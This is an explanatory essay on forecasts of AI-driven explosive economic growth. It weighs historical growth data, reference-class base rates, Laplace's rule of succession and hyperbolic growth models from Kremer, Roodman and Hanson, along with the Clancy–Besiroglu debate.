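# Weighing historical evidence and growth models in forecasts of AI-driven growth acceleration

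## What is being forecast, and what there is to go on

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the amount of goods and services that people produce. At the technological frontier, it has been slow and steady. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Some forecasters, many of them in the AI industry, expect advanced AI to end this steady pace. They think machines that can do most human work could raise growth to about ten times its recent rate. They call this explosive growth, usually defined as 30% a year or more for the world economy. No leading economy has ever sustained such a rate, so these forecasters rely on indirect evidence from the long record of past growth and the mathematical models economists use to explain it. Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same record and models.

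### Growth rates and what they add up to

The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Economists adjust both for inflation so that rising prices do not count as growth. GWP also equals population multiplied by average income, as the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy explained in a 2021 post. It can therefore double through a doubling of population, a doubling of average income, or some combination of changes in the two.

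Total output can grow just because population does, so economists often look at output per person instead. Frontier growth is growth in output per person in the countries with the most advanced technology, and economists usually use the United States as a proxy for them. Catch-up growth is the faster growth a poorer country can achieve by adopting technology already in use elsewhere.

Current growth rates are ordinary by these measures. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). US GDP has also grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). This is higher than the 2% for output per person because it measures total output. In the latest quarter, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the quarter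 before, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Small differences in a growth rate matter because each year's increase compounds on the earlier ones. An economy growing at a constant annual rate $g$ doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. That is about 23 years at 3% and under three years at 30%.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think people who name growth rates often lose sight of this. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest first deciding how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that would get it there. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

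| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

The table assumes the new growth rate starts immediately. Moll and Imas point out that growth would more likely rise over some years, so it would have to be faster in the later years to reach the same level. For instance, if growth stays at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, doubling requires 6.1% in each of the remaining ten.

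Some current forecasts of AI-driven growth are very large. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and of 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s. At the other extreme, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, according to *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025).

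Open Philanthropy's post uses familiar changes to illustrate what growth ten times as fast would mean in daily life. The United States and Britain electrified between 1880 and 1950; at ten times the speed, this would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken about four years. The tenfold speedup is an average, and some fields might not speed up at all.

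This arithmetic shows how large a claim a forecaster makes by naming a growth rate, but it does not rule out explosive growth. Even Moll and Imas, who think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, say that nothing in standard growth theory is inconsistent with it.

### Two trends that conflict

The most thorough early assessment was *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He began with the raw data and found two trends that lead to opposite forecasts.

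One piece of evidence is the steadiness of frontier growth. US output per person has grown at a close to constant rate of about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption. Growth in England and in Western Europe as a whole has been less steady. Extending the US trend to 2100 gives growth of about 2% a year for the frontier, and slightly more for gross world product, because population growth and catch-up growth add to it. Davidson calls this the standard story, and includes in it forecasts of a marked slowdown or a rise to, say, 4%.

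The other trend is the acceleration of GWP. By the estimates Davidson used, annual GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the next about 500. If the interval keeps shrinking this way, growth should reach 30% within decades. In one curve fitted to the data, output becomes infinite in 2047.

The figures come from David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimated GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of the cost of subsistence. Most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so the early part of the series is largely a history of population, and the population numbers are rough. Roodman quotes the compilers of one widely used set: "we haven't just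 pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its post that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. If so, growth did not speed up smoothly in the lead-up to the modern era, though it still rose greatly afterward. Growth in the distant past was certainly much slower than it is now.

The two trends also differ partly because one measures output per person in a single country and the other measures total world output, which rises with population. World population growth alone reached 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. But measuring both trends per person would not remove the conflict, because Davidson notes that output per person in the United States, England and France also sped up over the longer run. The two forecasts differ mostly in how far back the forecaster looks. Davidson would rely more on the recent trend for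 the near future, because its data are newer and better, and give the long trend more weight for forecasts further ahead. That seems a sensible default, but it only combines two trends and doesn't explain why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up.

### What a growth model is

Growth models are attempts to answer that. A growth model is a set of equations in which several inputs combine to produce output. The inputs are typically capital (machines, buildings, equipment), labour and the level of technology; some models add the skills of the workforce. A common form is

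$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $A$ technology. The exponents determine how much each input contributes. These ones match the values in a later review of the arguments, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. With them, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, and each further doubling costs twice as much for the same proportional gain. Economists call this diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy's post illustrates it with laptops: the first billion, given to the people who can use them best, raise output noticeably, but by the time there are ten billion the next billion do little, because there is nobody left to use them.

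The equations must also specify where next year's inputs come from. An input is endogenous if the model determines how it changes. Capital is almost always endogenous. People invest some fraction $s$ of output in new machines while a fraction $\delta$ of the old ones wears out, so capital changes each year by $sY - \delta K$. An input is exogenous if the modeller takes its path from outside the model, for example by basing the size of the workforce on United Nations population projections.

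How much a model's forecast is worth as evidence depends on this distinction. Davidson looked at several papers that project GWP to 2100. All of them treated labour as exogenous, and most treated technology as exogenous too, typically assuming that it improves at a constant rate. In such a model, investment in machines can't sustain growth because it has diminishing returns, so in the long run output per person grows at the same rate as technology. If the modeller assumes that technology improves by 2% a year, the model yields growth of 2% a year, but this gives no independent reason to expect that rate.

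Models with more endogenous inputs may derive technology from the number of researchers or, for earlier centuries, population from the food supply. They might be able to explain why growth rates change, but they require more assumptions that could be wrong. For AI, the important input is labour. A company can invest in more computers, but it can't manufacture more human workers. If AI systems running on those computers can do a worker's job, labour starts to behave like capital.

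### Where forecasters set the bar

Definitions of explosive growth differ. Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year at some time before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu require GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, which excludes rapid growth that only restores output lost in a disaster.

Moll and Imas use a lower threshold and a nearer date, asking whether advanced economies will grow by 10% a year or more within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline and don't address the economy of 2080 or 2100. Moll has also bet against the philosopher William MacAskill on a threshold between 10% and the higher one. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak.

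These differences can change who turns out to be right. Growth of 12% in the United States in 2036 would prove Moll and Imas wrong but still fall far short of what Davidson means by explosive. Growth that reached 30% in 2090 would support Davidson's scenario without contradicting Moll and Imas. The growth threshold also affects how much work AI would have to do. In simulations by the research group Epoch AI, growth can pass 20% a year once AI does 30% of all economically useful tasks, but Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50 to 70% of them.

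### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

The clearest statement of the dispute comes from Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate that the magazine Asterisk published in June 2023. Matt Clancy, an economist, was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy and wrote *New Things Under the Sun*, a running review of academic research on innovation. Tamay Besiroglu was a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and associate director of Epoch AI. (Open Philanthropy's money is on both sides here: it employed Clancy, Davidson and Roodman, and supported the review by Erdil and Besiroglu.)

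Besiroglu and Clancy agreed to assume AI far beyond the systems of 2023, able to do most or all of the tasks that people do, including running companies, designing and carrying out experiments, and directing films. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as annual growth at least ten times the average of the past century, lasting at least a decade. The threshold depends on the baseline, since ten times the 2% growth of frontier economies is 20% and ten times the 3% growth of gross world product is 30%. Over a decade, 20% growth multiplies output by about six and 30% growth by about fourteen. Both mostly discussed 20%, which Clancy equated to about 90 years of ordinary progress in ten, enough to get from covered wagons to rockets.

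On those terms, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a probability of 65%. Clancy gave it 10 to 20%, most of it near the bottom of the range. Both figures are conditional on such AI existing. Besiroglu thought there was about an 80% chance that it would exist this century. Multiplying 80% by 65% gives 52%, in line with the "about even" odds that Erdil and Besiroglu gave for widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

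Clancy and Besiroglu disagree less than you would think from their headline numbers. Clancy expects advanced AI to raise growth and does not rule out an explosion, since AI, unlike earlier machines, could produce new ideas. Besiroglu grants that an explosion would most likely need automation to speed up sharply or become complete, and ends by suggesting that any probability from 25% to 75% is a fair reading of the evidence. Clancy's upper figure is just below that range.

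Besiroglu and Clancy disagree about how much the historical evidence is worth. Besiroglu points to the accelerations that followed farming and industrialisation, and to double-digit catch-up growth in East Asia. Clancy answers that a sudden influx of intelligence caused none of these, and that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life while US growth stayed near 2%. They leave unresolved which of these cases belong in the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster compares with the present one. It is also unresolved whether the long acceleration of GWP can still inform a forecast, given that frontier growth stopped accelerating more than a century ago.

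Clancy accepts Besiroglu's account of what the growth models imply if AI can replace workers. But he doubts that it would replace them everywhere at once, and expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow it down. This leaves open how much work humans would have to keep doing to hold growth near its present rate, and whether a century of automation without acceleration is evidence against Besiroglu or shows only that past machines did too little. Clancy also distrusts the models in conditions so far from those they were built to explain. All the frontier data come from growth of around 2%, so it is unclear what could justify trusting a model at 20%.

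Besiroglu's reply is partly about the burden of proof. He argues that history is reason enough to judge the case for explosive growth on its merits now, without waiting for watertight models of what AI would do to the economy. If he is right, that still leaves open how to turn a mixed historical record and contested models into a probability, and why two well-informed people who did so arrived at 65% and 10 to 20%.

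## Which past events count as precedents

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of the last 100 tunnels in a country ran over budget, the builder of the next one can start from a 30% chance of an overrun before looking at the plans. Roodman applies this idea to the world economy in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to challenge an inside view, which rests on the details of the case, with an outside view, which rests on base rates. Roodman thinks a reasonable inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries have less and less catching up to do.

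A tenfold acceleration of growth has at least four plausible reference classes, and they lead to very different forecasts. Choosing precedents is easier for a tunnel, because everyone agrees on what a tunnel is.

### Farming and industry

The most encouraging class for someone who expects explosive growth contains two events, the spread of farming (the Neolithic revolution) and the industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats them as two instances of one thing. Hanson divides history into growth modes. Within a mode the world economy doubles at a steady pace, and then it switches to a much faster one. The data are estimates of world output over two million years, again inferred mostly from population. These are the modes in the version that Hanson prefers:

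| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In each mode, the economy grows over a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy passes a certain size, density or level of technology.

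Hanson then asks what another switch would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. If growth sped up by the same factors as before, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, but both dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. A second version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, gives dates from 1963 to 2162 and doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Doubling in four years is growth of 19% a year, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" the economy would double in days.

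The preferred version also overestimates current growth. It gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12% a year, and places the midpoint of the switch from farming to industry in 2020. Under the model's equations, growth at the midpoint is halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5%, but the world economy is growing at about 3%. An error this large about the current mode is a reason to doubt the model's predictions about the next one.

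Of the two events, the industrial acceleration is beyond doubt. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, repeats an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that doesn't rely on ancient statistics. People die below a certain level of consumption, and US income per person is now about 100 times that level. If it had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been at that minimum around 1790. People were alive before then, so earlier growth must have been much slower.

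The evidence for the Neolithic acceleration is much weaker. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor". In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of long-run growth doubted that "fancy math" on such data improves much on "hand-wavy verbal debate".

Jones also objects to describing these events as tenfold rises in growth. If growth before industry was 0.3% a year, then 3% is ten times as fast. If it was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, though, growth rose by about three percentage points. Another rise of that size would bring growth to perhaps 6%, and nothing in history resembles the 27-point rise needed to go from 3% to 30%.

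Davidson replied to Jones by imagining two economists arguing in 1600. One argues that 3% growth would be unheard of because growth has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, and turns out to be wrong. Davidson also proposed counting a past growth rate only if societies sustained it through several doublings of output, which prevents anyone from picking an arbitrarily low starting point. Both replies seem fair, but they don't show that ratios of growth rates are the right measure. Ratios are natural if whatever speeds up growth multiplies the existing rate, but two events can't establish that causal claim.

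### Catching up

China, the largest of Besiroglu's East Asian examples, grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, according to Davidson. That multiplied its output by about 34.

A country at the frontier has nobody to copy, though, and growth in the East Asian economies fell well short of 30% a year. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls that rate unprecedented even for countries catching up fast. East Asia does show that a very large society can put up the buildings, move the workers and absorb the upheaval that 10% growth brings. Davidson cites this against the objection that human institutions couldn't cope with explosive growth, which would be about three times as fast.

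A base rate for catch-up growth has to include the countries that failed to catch up. Jones notes that most people live in countries that have not managed to use the technology already available, where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than at the frontier and sometimes 100 times lower. All of these countries had the chance to catch up, so double-digit growth is much rarer in this class than a list of East Asian successes suggests.

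Catch-up growth could matter more directly because most forecasts of explosive growth are for the whole world, which has plenty of room to catch up. Davidson pointed out to Jones that average output is about $10,000 per person, while some people consume over $1 million a year. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise a hundredfold, and doing this in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. This would require few inventions beyond the AI itself. But Jones names bad governance as a common reason why countries stay poor, and it isn't clear that AI would fix that.

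### Great technologies and quiet years

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for an invention that changes work across most industries, such as electricity. AI looks like another, so this class of past events is the most similar to it. But the class weighs against expecting AI to speed up growth, because Clancy's three examples (electricity, chemistry and computers) left no visible mark on US growth. Computing is the clearest case. Jones points out that the number of calculations a given sum will buy has grown by more than 30% a year, while US productivity growth has if anything slowed. Besiroglu answers that none of these technologies could fully replace a worker, which would make them poor precedents for AI that could. Whether that explains the steady growth depends on bottlenecks.

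The last class includes every year since about 1870, regardless of technology. Forecasters who rely on it can reach extreme conclusions. Davidson examined statistical models fitted to data since 1900, in which growth varies around a constant long-run average. They predict average growth of about 2% to 2100, with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% is more than 25 standard deviations away, so its probability is practically zero. However, the modellers assumed that the long-run average doesn't change, so the data couldn't count as evidence for or against an acceleration.

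### Turning the classes into probabilities

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record. Suppose something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials. The obvious estimate is $s/n$, but after three failures that gives a probability of zero, which is far too confident. Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance $p$ of success and that, before any trials, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The record then makes some values more likely than others. Averaging over them gives the chance that the next trial succeeds:

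$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Here a success is an acceleration of growth by a factor of ten or more, and the forecast covers the 24 years to 2050. With two accelerations in 10,000 years, the chance for next year is 3/10,002, or about 0.7% over 24 years. (The plain frequency, without the imaginary cases, gives 0.5%.) After $n$ years with no acceleration, the chance of at least one in the next $m$ years is $m/(n+m+1)$. After 150 years without an acceleration, the chance over the next 24 is 24/175, or about 14%. The table shows some variations.

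| What counts as a trial | Trials | Accelerations | Chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the last 10,000 years | 10,000 | 2 | 0.7% by 2050 |
| Each of the last two million years | 2,000,000 | 2 | 0.004% by 2050 |
| Each doubling of world output since hunting began | about 27 | 2 | 10% in the next doubling |
| Each year since the 1870s | 150 | 0 | 14% by 2050 |
| Electricity, chemistry, computers | 3 | 0 | 20% for the next technology |
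| The same three, plus steam | 4 | 1 | 33% for the next technology |

A record with no accelerations gives a probability about twenty times higher than a record with two. This is because Laplace's rule starts at 50% for the first year, and 150 years is too short to remove the influence of that assumption. Fifty years without an acceleration would have given 32%, so the 14% mostly reflects how short the record is. The starting date also biases the estimate, because a count that begins in the 1870s leaves out most of the industrial acceleration.

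The 10,000-year count has the opposite bias because it starts just before farming spread. If it started with Hanson's hunters instead, the same two events would give 0.004%. A worse problem is that it weights all years equally, although a year in which four million people lived by foraging surely offered less chance of an economic revolution than a year with eight billion people and modern science. It also treats an acceleration as a single-year event, although the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about five centuries.

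If the chance of another acceleration depends on the size of the economy, as Hanson suggests, doublings of output are a better unit than years. Hanson's updated figures give about 27 doublings so far. The next doubling will take 23 or 24 years at current growth, so the two past accelerations now imply a chance of about 10% by 2050. But a third of the 27 doublings come from the hunting era, for which the data are little better than guesses.

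Three technologies are too few for a reliable estimate, so the result depends on which technologies are listed and on Laplace's starting assumption. Adding steam to the list and crediting it with the industrial revolution raises the estimate from 20% to 33%, while a list of ten technologies that all left growth unchanged would lower it to 8%. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of $p$ near 0 and 1, lowers the 20% to 12.5%. None of these estimates includes a date for the acceleration, and all of them assume that AI belongs on the list.

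The answer ranges from 0.004% to 33% depending on the choice of reference class, though the arithmetic is correct every time. The answers below 1% are weaker because they give a year in the Stone Age the same weight as a year now, which few people would defend once they noticed it.

### The forecaster of 1750

Besiroglu calls accelerations of roughly this size "something of a historical norm" and argues only that, together with East Asia's growth, they help rule out a very low prior (the probability assigned before considering the arguments about AI itself). Clancy agrees that history gives explosive growth "some chance", but objects that a sudden influx of intelligence, the proposed cause this time, has never sped up growth before.

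An example from Davidson is a good test of both arguments. In 1750, world output had never grown much faster than 0.3% a year. A forecaster who expected growth to stay within its past range would have dismissed 3% as absurd, yet growth passed 3% shortly after 1900.

The Industrial Revolution supports Besiroglu's claim. A forecaster in 1750 who knew of the Neolithic acceleration and applied Laplace's rule would have counted one acceleration in about 9,750 years and estimated a 3% chance of another in the next 150. That chance is low, but high enough to make steam engines worth watching. A forecaster who started at one in a million would have needed overwhelming evidence to take steam engines seriously.

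Clancy's reply is less convincing as a reason for doubt. A new cause never has a precedent until it has worked once, so the lack of one can't count for much. In 1750, for example, no past acceleration had come from machines that burn coal. Clancy is right on the narrower point that farming and steam are not evidence that intelligence in particular speeds up growth. Many other things were new in 1750 and did nothing for growth. To pick out steam in advance, a forecaster would have needed an argument about how it could affect the whole economy, and the same is true of AI today.

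There are two possible precedents for an influx of intelligence. Hanson identifies a growth mode before hunting, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and notes that economic growth seems to have required a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. This connects intelligence with the start of growth, but the change was spread over half a billion years. Besiroglu points to a closer precedent, the population explosions caused by farming and industry, which meant more minds to produce ideas. Whether that is why growth accelerated depends on the theory of growth, but if it is, an influx of AI workers would resemble the past more than Clancy allows.

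The year 1750 was also picked with hindsight. A forecaster in 1000 who predicted no tenfold acceleration in the next century would have been right, and so would one in 1900. The example proves that a forecast of growth staying in its usual range can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail. Davidson also mentions that by 1750 people had already seen populations grow quickly after plagues or on newly settled land, so a forecaster then had some hint that 3% growth was possible.

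### The ignorance story

Someone who finds all these classes unsatisfactory can adopt what Davidson calls the ignorance story. According to this story, nobody knows for sure why growth rose so much over 10,000 years, so nobody knows whether it will rise again. Nobody knows for sure why frontier growth has been so steady since 1870 either, or how long that will last.

This is a good reason not to rule out explosive growth. Davidson argues that to rule it out, you have to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which you can't do while professing ignorance. To do so, people who believe in growth modes would likewise have to explain why growth has jumped before but won't again. Being unable to imagine a cause is not enough, because people in 1600 could not have imagined the factories to come.

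But the ignorance story gives no reason to expect explosive growth. It allows for a long slowdown just as much as an acceleration, and it doesn't predict when either would happen. Davidson thinks anyone who accepts Hanson's growth modes should treat the predicted timing of the next one as highly uncertain, because such breaks may follow no pattern.

It doesn't supply a number either, since a 1% chance and a 20% chance are both consistent with not ruling something out. Davidson gives a number for a closely related case. If AI able to replace workers doesn't arrive in time, he puts the chance of explosive growth this century from some other cause at 2%, and considers 5 to 10% reasonable. His figure is low because he mostly trusts theories in which past growth sped up as the population rose. Under those theories, growth could speed up again only with AI or another technology that multiplies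 the number of minds.

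## Extending the long-run acceleration of growth

A base rate treats each past acceleration as a separate event. A forecaster can also fit a single curve to the whole record of world output and extend it. The most dramatic forecasts come from fitting a hyperbola, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

### How hyperbolic growth works

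Let $Y$ be gross world product, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$g = aY^b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. The exponent $b$ determines how strongly growth responds to size. If it is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If it is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. At 0.55, an estimate discussed below, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, and each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. The intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years.

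The date of infinity follows from the growth equation. Output rises by $gY = aY^{1+b}$ a year, which means that $Y^{-b}$ falls at the constant speed $ab$. Anything that falls at a constant speed reaches zero on a definite date, $T$, so at time $t$ we have $Y^{-b} = ab(T-t)$. When $Y^{-b}$ reaches zero, $Y$ is infinite. Putting this back into the growth equation gives

$$g = \frac{1}{b(T-t)}$$

Growth therefore doubles every time the remaining time halves. With $b$ at 0.55 and $T$ in 2047, the curve looks like this:

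| Years left | Date | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1407 | 0.3% |
| 320 | 1727 | 0.6% |
| 160 | 1887 | 1.1% |
| 80 | 1967 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 2007 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 2027 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 2037 | 18% |
| 5 | 2042 | 36% |

Output grows 3.5-fold from each row to the next. The first fourfold rise in the growth rate takes 480 years and the last takes 15.

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues were the first to extend such a curve. In 1960, as Roodman recounts, they fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, presumably as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit the estimates very well, but population growth peaked only eight years later, in 1968.

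### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had no economic theory of why population should follow the curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one, from two assumptions. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology $A$ improves at a rate proportional to population $P$:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = cP$$

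The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. Land is fixed and extra workers on it add less and less, so output is $AP^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. Keeping income per person constant then requires population to grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Together the assumptions give

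$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,P$$

which is hyperbolic growth with $b$ equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates going back to one million BCE. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. When Kremer let the exponent on population vary, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4. The line no longer fits, since it gives population growth of 4.2% a year for eight billion people and the actual rate is about 1%. Kremer expected such a slowdown, because people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

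A second test doesn't need a long series of world totals. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut five inhabited regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have pulled ahead. Nobody knows how many people each region had, so Kremer assumed equal densities and ranked the regions by land area. This is how they compared in about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact:

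| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | The inhabitants had died out |

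The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area exactly. If all orders were equally likely, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island. Tasmanians had even lost the technology of making bone tools, which archaeologists have found there from earlier periods.

This is good evidence that isolated small populations innovate slowly, but weaker evidence for a hyperbola, because any positive effect of population on technology would produce the same order. Land area could also matter in other ways, for instance because a larger landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate. To make the exact equation reach the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer had to assume that population growth responded to population over six times as strongly as in the world data. Even then, the equation fit poorly, giving the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre,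 about a sixth of the estimate in the table. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the early figures explain part of the gap.

### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman moved from population to output and added chance. In the model of Roodman, growth at each moment is roughly

$$g = sY^B + \delta + \text{a random shock}$$

where $B$ plays the part of $b$ and $\delta$ allows for things wearing out or being lost. The mathematics resembles what financiers use to price stock options. Earlier modellers mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error that left later years unaffected. In Roodman's model a shock has lasting effects. A plague shrinks the economy, a smaller economy grows more slowly, and the takeoff comes later. Of 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, Roodman reports that one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still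 not done so by 5000 CE.

The preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain. The estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. World output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, so the fit is good by that measure. Starting from output in 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The median date for growth passing 30% a year is 2043, according to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*.

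Roodman also ran the model on other data, including the world output series of DeLong (1998), which uses Kremer's population figures. The date of infinity moves as follows:

| Data | Median date |
|---|---|
| Preferred series | 2047 |
| Preferred series, with old figures lowered by their margin of error | 2050 |
| Preferred series, with old figures raised by their margin of error | 2043 |
| Starting in one million BCE | 2041 |
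| Starting in one million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

Most of these dates are close together, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single choice about the ancient figures. The rows with data ending in 2000 are less reassuring, because a forecaster who ran the preferred version that year would have expected infinity in 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data made the predicted date 16 years later, so it was only three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000. On DeLong's series, the median date has already passed.

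The fit also depends on using total output. When Roodman used output per person instead, for the world and for France as a stand-in for the technological frontier, the typical simulated path exploded by 6600 BCE. Income per person barely moved for thousands of years and then rose sharply, and a curve that bends gradually can't reproduce that.

### Too fast, then too slow

Even for total output, the model fits two large parts of modern history poorly. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. If the model were right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Three high results in a row suggest that something changed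 with the industrial revolution that the model doesn't capture.

Since 1960, however, growth has been lower than the model predicts. The simple curve in the first table shows the same pattern. It gives 1.2% growth for 1900, when actual growth was near 3%, and 8.7% for 2026, when the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1%. To stay on course for 2047, growth would have to pass 10% around 2029. The version of the paper that Roodman posted in May 2026 still uses data ending in 2019.

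*Hyperbolic growth* argues that the model's recent miss should be judged by how much the economy has grown, not by how many years have passed, because size drives growth in the model. This makes the miss look worse. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965, which is a long period by that measure. With $B$ at 0.55, those doublings should have tripled the growth rate from around 6% to about 19%, but it fell to around 3.5%.

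Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that this one may be a pause lasting a century. That is possible, but a pause would delay the explosion. If the growth rate began rising with the size of the economy again now, from 3.1% and with the same exponent, it would reach 30% around 2079 and infinity around 2086, about four decades later than projected. This would happen only if something restarted the acceleration.

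### A slope or a staircase

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a smooth acceleration for AI to restart. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend. A single change from one kind of economy to another fits the evidence at least as well. Unlike wandering foragers, farmers could accumulate draught animals and cleared land. Industrial societies later gained fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Garfinkel thinks differences like these explain faster growth better than the number of inventors does.

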